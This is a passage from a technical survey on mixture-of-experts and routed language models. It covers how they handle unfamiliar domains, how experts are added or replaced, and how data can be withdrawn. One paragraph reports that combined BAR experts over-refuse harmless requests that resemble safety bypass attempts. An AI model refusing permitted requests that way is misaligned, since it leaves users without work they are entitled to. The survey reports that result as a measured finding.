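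A trained gate can give nearly all the weight to the wrong expert on an unfamiliar domain. It computes the experts' weights from features of the input, and training fits those weights only to the kinds of input in the training sample. The softmax also uses only the differences between the experts' scores, so a text that suits no expert can get the same weights as a text that suits one of them well. Suppose a linear gate scores two experts three points apart on ordinary code, giving the leading expert 95% of the weight. An unfamiliar input whose feature vector has the same direction but twice the length doubles the gap to six points and raises that weight to 99.8%. If the other expert is better on this input, the gated system's loss could exceed that expert's by up to 6.0 nats per word.

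### Eight new domains in Branch-Train-Merge

Li and colleagues report the main positive result. They trained experts on eight domains, including web text and US court opinions, and tested them on eight others, including GitHub code and COVID-19 research papers. They kept the experts frozen and combined their predictions using a Bayes posterior. They trained the pooled model on equal shares of the eight training domains, with the same training compute as the seed model and the experts together.

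The table gives average perplexity on the eight unseen domains. It includes two control systems with the same training budget. One is an ensemble of eight models trained on random splits of the data, and the other consists of domain experts that started from random parameters instead of a shared seed model.

| Parameters per model | Pooled model | Domain experts | Random splits | Domain experts, no seed model |
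|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 25.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 | 23.4 |
| 350 million | 20.8 | 18.6 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| 750 million | 19.3 | 16.7 | 20.9 | 19.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 18.4 | 16.3 | 20.4 | 17.8 |

The domain experts' perplexity is 11% to 13% lower than the pooled model's, a gap of roughly 0.11 to 0.14 nats per token. The gap is slightly larger than on the training domains at every size except the smallest. Li and colleagues repeated the smallest experiment with eight random seeds, and the standard deviations were below 0.2, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. They also tested an earlier design in which the models share everything except the feed-forward blocks, which specialise by domain. Its perplexity fell between that of the pooled model and that of the separate experts at all four sizes.

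The random-split ensemble did worse than the pooled model, so averaging eight models doesn't by itself explain the domain experts' lead. Part of the ensemble's deficit comes from its training budget. The seed model used half of the budget and its eight copies shared the rest, so each copy, including the seed's training, processed only about 56% as many tokens as the pooled model. Li and colleagues suggest that the eight models made similar errors and that averaging them therefore could not make up the difference. The domain experts had the same budget and did much better, so the division by domain matters.

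Shared training also matters, especially on new domains. At 1.3 billion parameters, experts without a seed model did nearly as well on the training domains as those with one (perplexity 13.3 versus 13.0). On the unseen domains they kept less than a third of the lead over the pooled model, and at 350 million parameters they did worse than the pooled model. The best share of the budget for the seed phase was about 20–50% for the training domains and 50–80% for the unseen ones, so a developer who expects unfamiliar data would do better to specialise later.

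Varied seed data help but aren't necessary for the combined experts to beat the pooled model. In a separate run with 125-million-parameter models, the experts' perplexity on the unseen domains was 22.7 with a seed model trained on all eight training domains and 24.9 with one trained only on JavaScript. The pooled model scored 25.5.

### Why the specialised experts did better

Li and colleagues used 100 sequences from each test domain to set the posterior's starting weights, so the gated system had a small sample that the pooled model didn't. This sample can't explain the gated system's lead if their code follows their published equations. Equal starting weights would raise its loss on each 1,024-token sequence by at most log 8, or 2.08 nats. That is about 0.002 nats per token, compared with a lead of more than 0.1.

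The same equations rule out blending as the source of the lead. A mixture weighted by a Bayes posterior never gives a complete sequence a higher probability than the best expert does, as the two-word example illustrates. The lead must therefore come from sequences that a single expert predicts better than the pooled model does.

That is surprising because each expert had much less training than the pooled model. If the seed data were balanced, an expert saw its own domain as often as the pooled model did and the other seven domains half as often. Unlike the pooled model, the expert finished its training on a single domain. This evidently helps with related text from a new source, and the posterior then only has to identify the right expert.

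The lead also depends on which resource is scarce. Eight experts of 1.3 billion parameters have 10.4 billion in total, compared with 1.3 billion for the pooled model. Eight 350-million-parameter experts, with 2.8 billion in total, reached a perplexity of 18.6 on the unseen domains. The 1.3-billion-parameter pooled model reached 18.4 with less than half as many parameters, but took about four times as much GPU time to train. The experts are the better choice here if training compute is limited, and the larger pooled model is better if memory or the compute for running every expert is limited.

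Averaging the experts' parameters with equal weights gives a single model that takes much less compute to run, but it did worse than the pooled model on the unseen domains at every size (19.5 compared with 18.4 at the largest). Weighting the parameters by the posterior for the test domain worked better and beat the pooled model at the three larger sizes.

### How close the new domains are to the old ones

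Li and colleagues later trained 64 experts of 350 million parameters each and tested them on 16 new domains, including legal contracts. The table shows the experts with the highest posterior weights for five of these domains.

| Unseen domain | Highest-weighted experts |
|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Film and TV reviews 0.66, book reviews 0.11 |
| TeX | StackExchange 0.64, Markdown 0.22 |
| Tweets about COVID-19 | Twitter 0.48, news from 2021 0.29 |
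| Legal contracts | General web text 0.30, case law 0.21, Supreme Court opinions 0.14 |
| Congressional bills | Supreme Court opinions 0.21, general web text 0.13, StackExchange 0.11 |

Film reviews and tweets are new sources more than new kinds of text, since the training data included other film reviews and tweets. Contracts and congressional bills are a better test of unfamiliar domains, and their weights are spread more widely across the experts. Within a long sequence, the posterior usually settles on a few experts, so the spread probably comes from different experts getting the most weight in different documents.

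On both training and unseen domains, the 64 experts performed about as well as a pooled model with 1.3 billion parameters. The experts used 2,565 GPU-hours, compared with 6,144 for the pooled model. Li and colleagues deliberately left the compute unequal to show the saving. The experts have 22.4 billion parameters in total, about 17 times as many as the pooled model. Using only the eight highest-weighted experts barely raised perplexity, but even those eight have 2.8 billion parameters in total.

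### Unseen languages

One later version of the method, c-BTM, instead groups documents automatically by the words they contain. Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues extended it to 16 languages in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024). They trained eight copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter multilingual model on separate clusters of documents, froze them, and averaged their predictions. The gate compares the words so far with each cluster's typical vocabulary and gives more weight to the models trained on closer clusters.

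Blevins and colleagues trained each system on 21 billion tokens, and the gated experts had lower perplexity than the pooled model on 14 of the 16 training languages. The researchers then tested the systems on four languages that were in neither the starting model's training data nor the new data.

| Unseen language | Starting model | Pooled model | Gated experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani | 1,467 | 740 | 722 |
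| Hebrew | 1,817 | 685 | 816 |
| Polish | 212 | 161 | 179 |
| Swedish | 105 | 93 | 99 |

The gated experts did better only on Azerbaijani, by 0.02 nats per token. They did worse by 0.17 nats on Hebrew, 0.11 on Polish and 0.07 on Swedish. None of these models would be usable in the four languages, so the ranking has little practical value, but it contradicts the idea that gated experts are generally more robust to new domains.

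The gate is one likely cause. Hebrew shares very few words with the training languages, so comparing vocabularies gives the gate almost no basis for choosing an expert. A Bayes posterior would have adapted as it processed the text, although it couldn't have improved on the best expert. The experts' training may also be a cause. Each expert trained on about an eighth of the tokens and a narrower range of languages, while the pooled model trained on all of them, and variety may matter more when nothing in the training data closely resembles the test language. Blevins and colleagues didn't test the two explanations separately.

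### Experts that share a network

Much of the other evidence on mixtures of experts under shift comes from systems that don't freeze their experts, but train several prediction heads or blocks together with a shared network. One example, from image classification, is the jointly trained mixture-of-experts that beat ordinary training on a DomainBed dataset. Such results are relevant to how a gate should weight its experts, but they don't show that separately trained experts would do as well.

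*Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of weighting the experts when a language model is tested on examples where its shortcuts fail. Two sentences that share most of their words are often paraphrases, and a model can learn to rely on this overlap and then fail on pairs such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". Such pairs change the relation between input features and answers within a familiar task, which is different from introducing a new domain such as contracts.

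They trained a gate along with 5 to 15 expert heads on a shared BERT network, using a penalty to encourage the gate to send different inputs to different heads. After training, they replaced the gate's weights with one of two rules. One gives every expert equal weight. The other is pessimistic. It scores each answer by the lowest probability any expert gives it, then picks the answer with the highest score.

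Suppose three experts give "paraphrase" probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.02, and the gate weights them at 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The gated probability is 0.84 and the equal average is 0.57, so both rules choose "paraphrase". The pessimistic rule scores each answer by the lowest probability any expert gives it. "Paraphrase" scores 0.02 and "not a paraphrase" scores 0.10, so this rule chooses "not a paraphrase". With only two possible answers, its choice always depends only on the highest and lowest expert probabilities.

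The table gives accuracy on familiar test data and on data where the shortcut fails. The three tasks are judging whether one sentence follows from another, detecting paraphrases and checking facts.

| Weighting | Inference, familiar | Inference, shifted | Paraphrase, familiar | Paraphrase, shifted | Facts, familiar | Facts, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single BERT model | 84.4 | 55.2 | 91.5 | 36.7 | 86.7 | 58.5 |
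| Trained gate | 84.4 | 59.4 | 91.4 | 34.9 | 87.0 | 58.9 |
| Equal weights | 83.0 | 63.6 | 89.1 | 47.0 | 87.6 | 62.2 |
| Pessimistic rule | 81.0 | 67.2 | 83.8 | 55.7 | 85.3 | 61.8 |

On all three tasks, the trained gate did worse on the shifted data than equal weights over the same experts, so the gate's weights suppressed useful information in the experts. The pessimistic rule helped most where the shift was most severe, but it lowered accuracy on familiar paraphrases by 7.6 points, and its 55.7% accuracy on shifted paraphrases was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Results on the shifted paraphrases also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 points over five runs for both simple rules.

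*Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by Jeong, Kahng and Kim, presents MEDRO, a method designed to reduce the harm from choosing the wrong expert. It trains one prediction head per domain on top of shared features. The training objective includes each head's loss on its own domain and the highest loss of any head on any domain. With three domains, that highest loss is taken over nine head-domain pairs, six of which match a head with the wrong domain. If no head's loss exceeds some level on any known domain, the loss from weighting the heads equally can't exceed that level on any mixture of those domains. This limit doesn't extend to new domains, so whether the method helps there has to be tested.

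Jeong and colleagues tested MEDRO on three WILDS datasets with unseen test domains. On tissue slides, MEDRO's accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 84.2% for ordinary training from a pretrained network and 68.4% for group DRO. Pretraining alone had raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 70.8% to 84.2%, so it helped much more than the separate heads did. On wildlife photographs, MEDRO scored 31.5 and ordinary training 31.0, a difference well within the variation between runs. On poverty estimates from satellite images, the correlation with the true values was 0.80 for MEDRO and 0.78 for ordinary training.

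These results used equal weights for the heads. Jeong and colleagues report results for a trained gate only on shifts between known groups, where it raised average worst-group accuracy from 69.5% to 70.0% across eight datasets. Their experiments therefore give some support for training experts on each other's domains, but none for using a trained gate on an unseen domain.

### Routers that pick one whole model

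A router that sends each question to a single model can't blend predictions or correct a poor choice partway through the answer. The candidate models stay frozen, so any performance loss under shift comes from the router's choices and how well the candidates handle the new questions.

In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) trained routers to choose among nine language models. Their own router, SharedTrunkNet, runs a question through separate open-weight models and uses their internal activations to predict which of the nine will answer correctly. The other routers mostly use the question's text. In one test, Varshney and colleagues trained each router on science and mathematics questions from an exam benchmark and tested it on the benchmark's humanities and social science questions. In the other, they held out Humanity's Last Exam, a set of research-level questions, for testing.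 The table compares each router with a version trained on all the benchmarks.

| Router | Change on related subjects (points) | Hard exam, included in training | Hard exam, left out | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedTrunkNet | −0.74 | 44.33 | 32.90 | −11.43 |
| Per-model network | −0.40 | 39.02 | 12.82 | −26.20 |
| Shared text network | −1.26 | 42.94 | 30.86 | −12.08 |
| Matrix factorisation | −4.11 | 41.63 | 19.02 | −22.61 |
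| Nearest neighbours | −0.43 | 29.80 | 23.43 | −6.37 |
| GraphRouter | −5.68 | 49.96 | 32.90 | −17.06 |

Varshney and colleagues describe the 0.74-point loss as the smallest of any router, but two others lost less. One of them, the per-model network, lost the most on the hard exam. A test on related subjects is therefore a poor guide to how a router will handle truly unfamiliar questions. The nearest-neighbour router, which relies on results for the most similar training questions, lost the fewest points on the hard exam but still scored well below SharedTrunkNet.

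Some of these losses may be overstated. The usual test split has about 2,170 questions, but the related-subject test has 3,503. Unless Varshney and colleagues used a different split for that test, the comparison version had trained on at least 1,300 of its questions. GraphRouter's results are consistent with this, because it had the highest comparison score in both tests although it was one of the weaker routers in the main experiment.

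The routers also failed on the hard exam by a measure that doesn't depend on that comparison. Varshney and colleagues measured how well each router, trained without the exam, could rank questions a given model would get right above questions it would get wrong. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SharedTrunkNet scored 0.64 and the others scored 0.56 or less, so most were close to guessing.

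Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis (2026), in *SeLMRoute*, used 15 datasets to study a router that chooses among 20 smaller models. A language model first estimates what each question requires, such as the depth of reasoning or the need for recent information. A second model uses those estimates to predict how each candidate will perform. On familiar datasets, the router averaged 72.6% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for always using Qwen3-8B, the best single candidate.

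The accuracy of Perifanis and colleagues' router fell to 67.0% when they left the test dataset out of training, and to 65.7% when they left out its whole domain, such as mathematics or code. A router based on ordinary text embeddings scored 67.3% in both cases. Perifanis and colleagues mainly compare the routers with one another, and by that standard theirs does fairly well. But both routers scored below the 69.2% from using Qwen3-8B for everything.

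The router thus gains 3.4 points on familiar questions and loses 3.6 on questions from a new domain. If a share *s* of the questions comes from new domains, routing and the fixed model break even when

3.4 (1 − s) = 3.6 s,

or at about 49%. With fewer unfamiliar questions than that, the router is still worth using. The comparison slightly favours the fixed model, because Perifanis and colleagues identified the best candidate from its results on all 15 datasets, including those they left out of the router's training.

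Perifanis and colleagues attribute the decline to the router's training data. A router that has never trained on mathematics can still produce an accurate description of a mathematics question. But it lacks evidence of how each candidate model performs on such questions, and improving the description wouldn't provide that evidence.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

Routing can also fail on familiar subjects when the next word is hard to predict. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* compares the experts a jointly trained model selected for a token with 32 sampled alternatives that need the same compute. In a 30-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems, the choice made little difference for about four fifths of tokens. On the hardest 7%, the model gave the correct next token a probability of 40.2% with the selected experts and 60.6% with the best alternative. The selected experts were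 the best of the 33 sets on only 0.8% of these tokens, whereas a random pick would be best on about 3%.

The 20.4-point gap overstates what a better router could achieve, because the comparison picks the best alternative after the correct token is known. The low ranking is stronger evidence of poor routing. These were not new domains, but unfamiliar text probably contains more of these uncertain tokens, so a router may be least reliable where its choice affects the result most.

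Training against the worst case can make the experts or the gate less fragile, but it provides no examples of a new domain. MEDRO and the methods of Cortes et al. and Dann et al. all take their worst cases from the training domains, and mixing prose, code and web text does not produce contracts.

Another approach is to use the trained gate on familiar data and switch to equal or pessimistic weights when the data look different. Honda and colleagues found that the similarity of the gate's weights across a batch of inputs might signal such a shift without requiring correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity rose from 0.02 on familiar inference data to 0.63 on the shifted data, and from 0.003 to 0.33 for paraphrases. For fact checking, it fell from 0.14 to 0.08. A rule triggered only by an increase would miss that shift, and one triggered by any change needs a threshold, which Honda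 and colleagues acknowledge is hard to set in cases like this one.

Perifanis and colleagues tested a fixed threshold on how uncertain the router's description of each question was. They set the threshold using familiar data, then rejected questions from new domains when the uncertainty was above it. This rejected only about 3% of those questions, and accuracy on the rest was 65.4%, compared with 65.3% without rejection. On familiar data, the same measure had been slightly better than the router's confidence at identifying the router's errors.

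The uncertainty signal failed on new domains because a question can be easy to describe and still be unlike anything in the router's training data. "Prove that this inequality holds" clearly calls for mathematical reasoning, so the measured uncertainty is low even if the router has never trained on mathematics. A better signal would measure how far the question is from questions on which the candidates' results are known. When that distance is large, the system could fall back on the best general model.

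## Adding, replacing or removing an expert when needs change

Falling back on a general model is reasonable for an occasional legal contract, but if contracts keep arriving, the developer will want to train on them. Needs also change when better code data become available or a publisher withdraws permission to use its articles.

### The cost of repeated updates

Adding contracts to a gated system takes one new expert and a short gate run, whereas a pooled model has to train again on the contracts and all the earlier data. For the pooled model, the *k*-th addition takes *k* domains' worth of training, so *n* additions take

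1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

The pooled model's total training grows with the square of the number of domains because each new domain lengthens every later run. Adding 20 domains one at a time takes 210 domains' worth of training for the pooled model and 20 for separate experts. Replacing one domain's data then takes another 20 for the pooled model and 1 for the experts.

Each retraining of the gate also uses data from every domain. If the gate trains on a 5% sample of each domain's data, twenty gate runs process 0.05 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 10.5 domains' worth of text. This total also grows quadratically with the number of domains, but it stays small until there are many.

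The saving from using experts depends on how often the developer updates the system. If the developer adds twelve domains one at a time, retraining a single model after each addition takes 1 + 2 + ... + 12 = 78 domains' worth of training. Adding them in three batches of four takes only 4 + 8 + 12 = 24. Training one expert per domain takes 12 either way. Batching therefore removes much of the saving, and adding all twelve domains at once removes all of it.

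The quadratic term can also be a small part of the total training data. If each retraining run has to repeat 50 domains' worth of general data, four separate additions take 4 × 50 + 10 = 210 domains' worth, and the quadratic term accounts for only 10 of them.

Using experts saves no training in a round that introduces a new starting model. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that upgrading theirs means retraining every expert. With eight domains, one such upgrade followed by four single-domain updates takes 8 + 4 = 12 domains' worth of training with experts and 5 × 8 = 40 with full retraining. If every update comes with a new starting model, the two options require the same amount of training.

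### Training the existing model on new data alone

The update to a pooled model that takes the least compute is to continue training it on the new domain, but this risks catastrophic forgetting. Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *CPR for LLMs*, measured this forgetting in two models, each fine-tuned separately on mathematics and medicine. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 school mathematics problems raised its average on three mathematics tests from 38.3 to 54.9, but lowered its average on three general tests from 63.4 to 48.9.

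They keep the original model and train a router that calls the fine-tuned one only for tokens where it is likely to help, which is about a third of them. Across the four combinations of model and domain, fine-tuning lowered general ability by 3.4 to 14.5 points. With routing, the loss was at most 0.5 points. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B and mathematics.

| System | Mathematics | General tests |
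|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.8 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Ensemble of the two | 55.8 | 58.3 |
| Router between the two | 56.1 | 61.4 |

The ensemble recovers most of the lost performance without a trained router, so keeping the original model matters more here than the routing method. A single model can sometimes avoid forgetting as well. With Llama, a modified training loss called LfU reached 59.0 on mathematics and kept 63.1 on the general tests. With Gemma, the same method reached only 44.8 and 52.6, so a developer can't rely on it.

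Morrison and colleagues found milder forgetting. A model they trained on four new domains in sequence scored 45.3 overall, compared with 47.8 for a model retrained on all of them through the same kinds of fine-tuning. The sequential model was worse by 5.1 points on chat, 4.4 on tool use and 3.7 on mathematics, and slightly better on safety.

### Four experts added to a 7-billion-parameter model

Morrison and colleagues call their method BAR, for Branch-Adapt-Route. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already chat and follow instructions, and trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The mathematics and code experts first went through mid-training, which continues pretraining on up to 50 billion tokens of domain text. They then had supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.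 The tool-use and safety experts had only supervised fine-tuning.

Morrison and colleagues then joined the four experts to the frozen original feed-forward blocks and trained the gate on 5% of the fine-tuning data. They tested the combined model on 19 benchmarks in seven categories, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the category scores.

| Category | Starting model | Retrained without mid-training | Retrained with mid-training | Combined experts |
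|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 28.5 | 28.6 | 27.0 | 28.4 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | 31.3 | 31.8 | 30.8 |
| Chat | 48.9 | 43.9 | 43.2 | 38.7 |
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 48.7 | 55.9 | 56.2 |
| Code | 11.8 | 43.6 | 59.6 | 49.9 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 45.3 | 45.9 | 45.6 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 92.8 | 90.4 | 94.0 |
| Overall | 31.3 | 47.8 | 50.5 | 49.1 |

The combined experts beat a model fully retrained without mid-training, but that comparison is uneven because two of the experts had mid-training. A fully retrained model that also had mid-training beats the experts by 1.4 points overall. Almost all of this gap comes from code, where the retrained model leads by 9.7 points, which adds 1.4 points to its average over seven categories. Across the other six, the two systems are nearly level on average, with the retrained model ahead on chat and the experts ahead on safety.

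Morrison and colleagues attribute the safety result to the order of training. In a single pipeline, reinforcement learning on mathematics and code comes after the safety examples and erodes what the model learned from them, whereas a separate safety expert never goes through that stage. This explanation is plausible, but the combined experts refuse more harmful requests partly because they refuse more requests of all kinds. On harmless requests that resemble attempts to bypass safety rules, they scored 88.0, while the model retrained without mid-training scored 98.8.

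The combined model is also larger than the retrained models. It has five sets of feed-forward blocks, about 25 billion parameters in total, and reaches its best score only with all five. The retrained models are dense networks of 7 billion parameters each. Morrison and colleagues did not retrain a 25-billion-parameter model on the pooled data, a comparison that would have shown how much of the experts' performance comes from extra capacity.

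These scores don't measure mixture shift directly, because the benchmarks test skills rather than mixing the training domains in known proportions, and the gate was trained on one fixed sample. They do suggest that full retraining would do much better on a workload dominated by code.

### What happens to the other experts

Morrison and colleagues also added the experts one at a time, retraining the gate after each addition.

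| Experts added so far | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Mathematics | 38.9 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 43.4 |
| Code | 42.3 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 38.5 |
| Tool use | 46.5 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 40.6 |
| Safety | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |

They conclude that the experts don't interfere with one another. The category averages support this, but the mathematics average combines two tests whose scores moved in opposite directions. As the other three experts were added, the score on GSM8K (school-level problems) rose from 75.8 to 80.8, while the score on MATH (competition problems) fell from 40.0 to 31.6, a loss of about a fifth. The chat score was ten points lower than the starting model's, although the combined model still contained the original feed-forward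 blocks.

One likely cause is that the merged model averages the shared layers, including the attention blocks, across the domain experts. The mathematics expert's changes to attention therefore have full weight when it is the only expert, half weight after the code expert is added, and a quarter once there are four. The MATH score fell at every step. A gate that combines only the predictions of separate frozen models would not dilute an expert in this way, though it could still give too much weight to the wrong one.

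Replacing an expert worked better. Morrison and colleagues replaced a code expert trained on older data with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. The new expert scored 20.7 points higher on code when tested alongside only the original blocks, and the combined model's code score rose by 16.5 points, from 33.4 to 49.9. Chat rose by 1.9 points, and no other category moved by more than half a point. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the combined model's mathematics score by 13.0 points, almost all of the 13.9 points the expert gained on its own.

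These updates needed general instruction data as well as data from the new domain. When Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned the mathematics expert on mathematics alone, its chat score fell to 15.7, compared with 40.9 when they mixed in general instruction data. The developer therefore has to keep the general data and train on some of it again for each expert.

Swapping experts is harder when they were trained together. To make this easier, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a 128-expert model in which all the words of a document had to use the same limited pool of experts. Keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts lowered its scores on subject-specific exams by about one point, compared with more than ten for an ordinary mixture-of-experts. They then fine-tuned 32 of the experts as a separate model and put them back. The full model improved but didn't match the 32 experts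 on their own.

### Training on data that owners cannot share

Full retraining is impossible if nobody may collect all the data in one place. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo for hospitals, publishers and other data owners in this position. They trained a 7-billion-parameter public model on one trillion tokens of web text. Each owner then trains a new set of feed-forward blocks on 50 billion tokens of private data and hands over those blocks with a routing vector, which the gate uses to represent that owner's domain. Shi and colleagues simulated the private collections with seven datasets, including news, code and Reddit posts.

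A version of FlexOlmo with four datasets was compared with a mixture-of-experts model trained on the pooled data. This model is a fairer baseline than a dense network because, like FlexOlmo, it has several sets of feed-forward blocks.

| System | Average score | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Pooled data, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
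| Pooled data, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo is slightly better than the pooled model for a fixed amount of compute, but the pooled model is better in all eight test categories when it trains on all the data. Code is again FlexOlmo's weak point. Its code expert scored 22.4 when used alone, which is higher than the combined system's score. With only 100 questions per task, small differences in this comparison are unreliable.

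With all eight datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 on a broader set of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Shi and colleagues also added experts for mathematics and code to a stronger checkpoint, trained on 4 trillion tokens. This model scored 52.8, while a dense model trained further from the same checkpoint with equal compute scored 49.8. FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much compute to run as the dense model.

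Each full-sized expert adds more than 4 billion parameters, so a model with experts from many owners needs a lot of memory to serve. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) replaced six of the released experts with low-rank corrections to the public model, without further training. The average benchmark score rose from 45.5 to 47.2, while the total size fell from 33.3 to 10.8 billion parameters. They chose each expert's rank partly from the same benchmarks, so the score may overstate the improvement, but the saving in memory is real. Reasoning tasks needed larger corrections than knowledge tasks.

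*MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) improved the public examples that stand in for private data when the gate is trained. On three question-answering tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 81.6, compared with 77.5 for FlexOlmo and 81.3 for a mixture-of-experts trained on the pooled private data. Averaging the experts' parameters gave 80.5, which suggests that these experts had not diverged much. MetaMoE also tunes all the experts together at the end, so they are no longer frozen and it is harder to remove one later.

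An expert model can reveal some of its training data even if the data's owner never shares them. Shi and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and counted how often at least one of ten continuations nearly reproduced the original. The rate was 1.6% for the mathematics expert alone, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with that expert and 0.1% for a public model that had never trained on the data. For sensitive data, they recommend training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model.

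### Withdrawing data

Shi and colleagues state that removing an expert guarantees the complete removal of its data. This is true of the basic version of FlexOlmo, because only the news expert's blocks and routing vector were trained on the news data. Deleting them leaves the same parameters the developer would have had if the news owner had never taken part.

The guarantee weakens if other parts of the system depend on the withdrawn data. FlexOlmo's optional gate tuning adjusts every routing vector while the news expert is present, so the developer would have to repeat that step without the news expert or skip it from the start. Skipping it lowered the average score from 52.4 to 51.3. In BAR, the averaged shared layers also contain changes learned from each expert's data, so the developer must recompute the average and retrain the gate. In MetaMoE, each expert's outputs influence the updates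 to all the others during the final joint tuning, and deleting an expert doesn't undo those updates.

Removing the data's influence is also different from removing a skill. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, news writing got worse and unrelated tasks barely changed. But the public model alone scores 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full system, so most of the ability never depended on the news data. This helps a developer who has lost the licence to some data, but removing an expert may not be enough for a developer who wants the model to be unable to do a task.

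The starting model is the biggest gap in the guarantee. Shi and colleagues filtered news out of their public training data, but a developer who downloads a pretrained model usually can't filter that model's training data. If it included the withdrawn articles, deleting the news expert doesn't remove what the starting model learned from them.

Deleting an expert can leave much of the knowledge it was meant to hold elsewhere in the model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added new experts to mixture-of-experts models that already contained knowledge of hazardous biology, and trained the models to move that knowledge into the new experts. In one model, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of the material from 79.4% to 64.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so the deletion removed little more than a quarter of the measurable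 knowledge. The rest was in the original experts and in shared parts such as attention.

Further training to disrupt the remaining knowledge lowered accuracy to 29.6%, but ordinary fine-tuning on instructions without the life-science material then raised it to 55.0%. Disrupting the knowledge without first moving it into separate experts was even less effective, with accuracy recovering from 37.4% to 82.0%. Removable experts therefore help even when the starting model has seen the material, but they fall far short of erasing the knowledge.

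Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, reach a similar limit with models that recognise people and vehicles across cameras. Their model has a core and a removable branch, and the images due for deletion train only the branch. With the branch off, three privacy attacks found about as little trace of those images as in a model retrained without them. But the developer has to know before training starts which images to keep out of the core, because switching off the branch can't satisfy a later request to delete images that trained the core.

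The same restriction applies to experts, because the choice of domains determines in advance what the developer can remove easily. The developer can withdraw all the news by deleting one expert, but withdrawing a single article means retraining the news expert on the remaining articles. That still takes less training than retraining on every domain. Splitting news into ten smaller experts would cut the retraining by about 90%, but each expert would learn from less data.

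Knowledge is harder to remove from jointly trained models. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) finds that the data to be forgotten activate several experts in models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, so changing one expert isn't enough. *GRIP* (2026) reports that existing removal methods for these models often just steer the router away from the relevant experts, so anyone with the model's parameters can force those experts to run and recover the knowledge.

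If the developer can't show from the training procedure that the data's influence is gone, they can only test for it. A membership inference test estimates whether a particular record was in the training data. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) warns that common versions overestimate how well records are protected, because an attacker who tailors the attack to each record does considerably better. It also describes an experiment in which researchers removed the most exposed tenth of the records and retrained, and other records became more exposed. A developer who retrains the news expert without one article should therefore also test the remaining articles. The frozen experts for other domains don't need new tests, since their parameters haven't changed.
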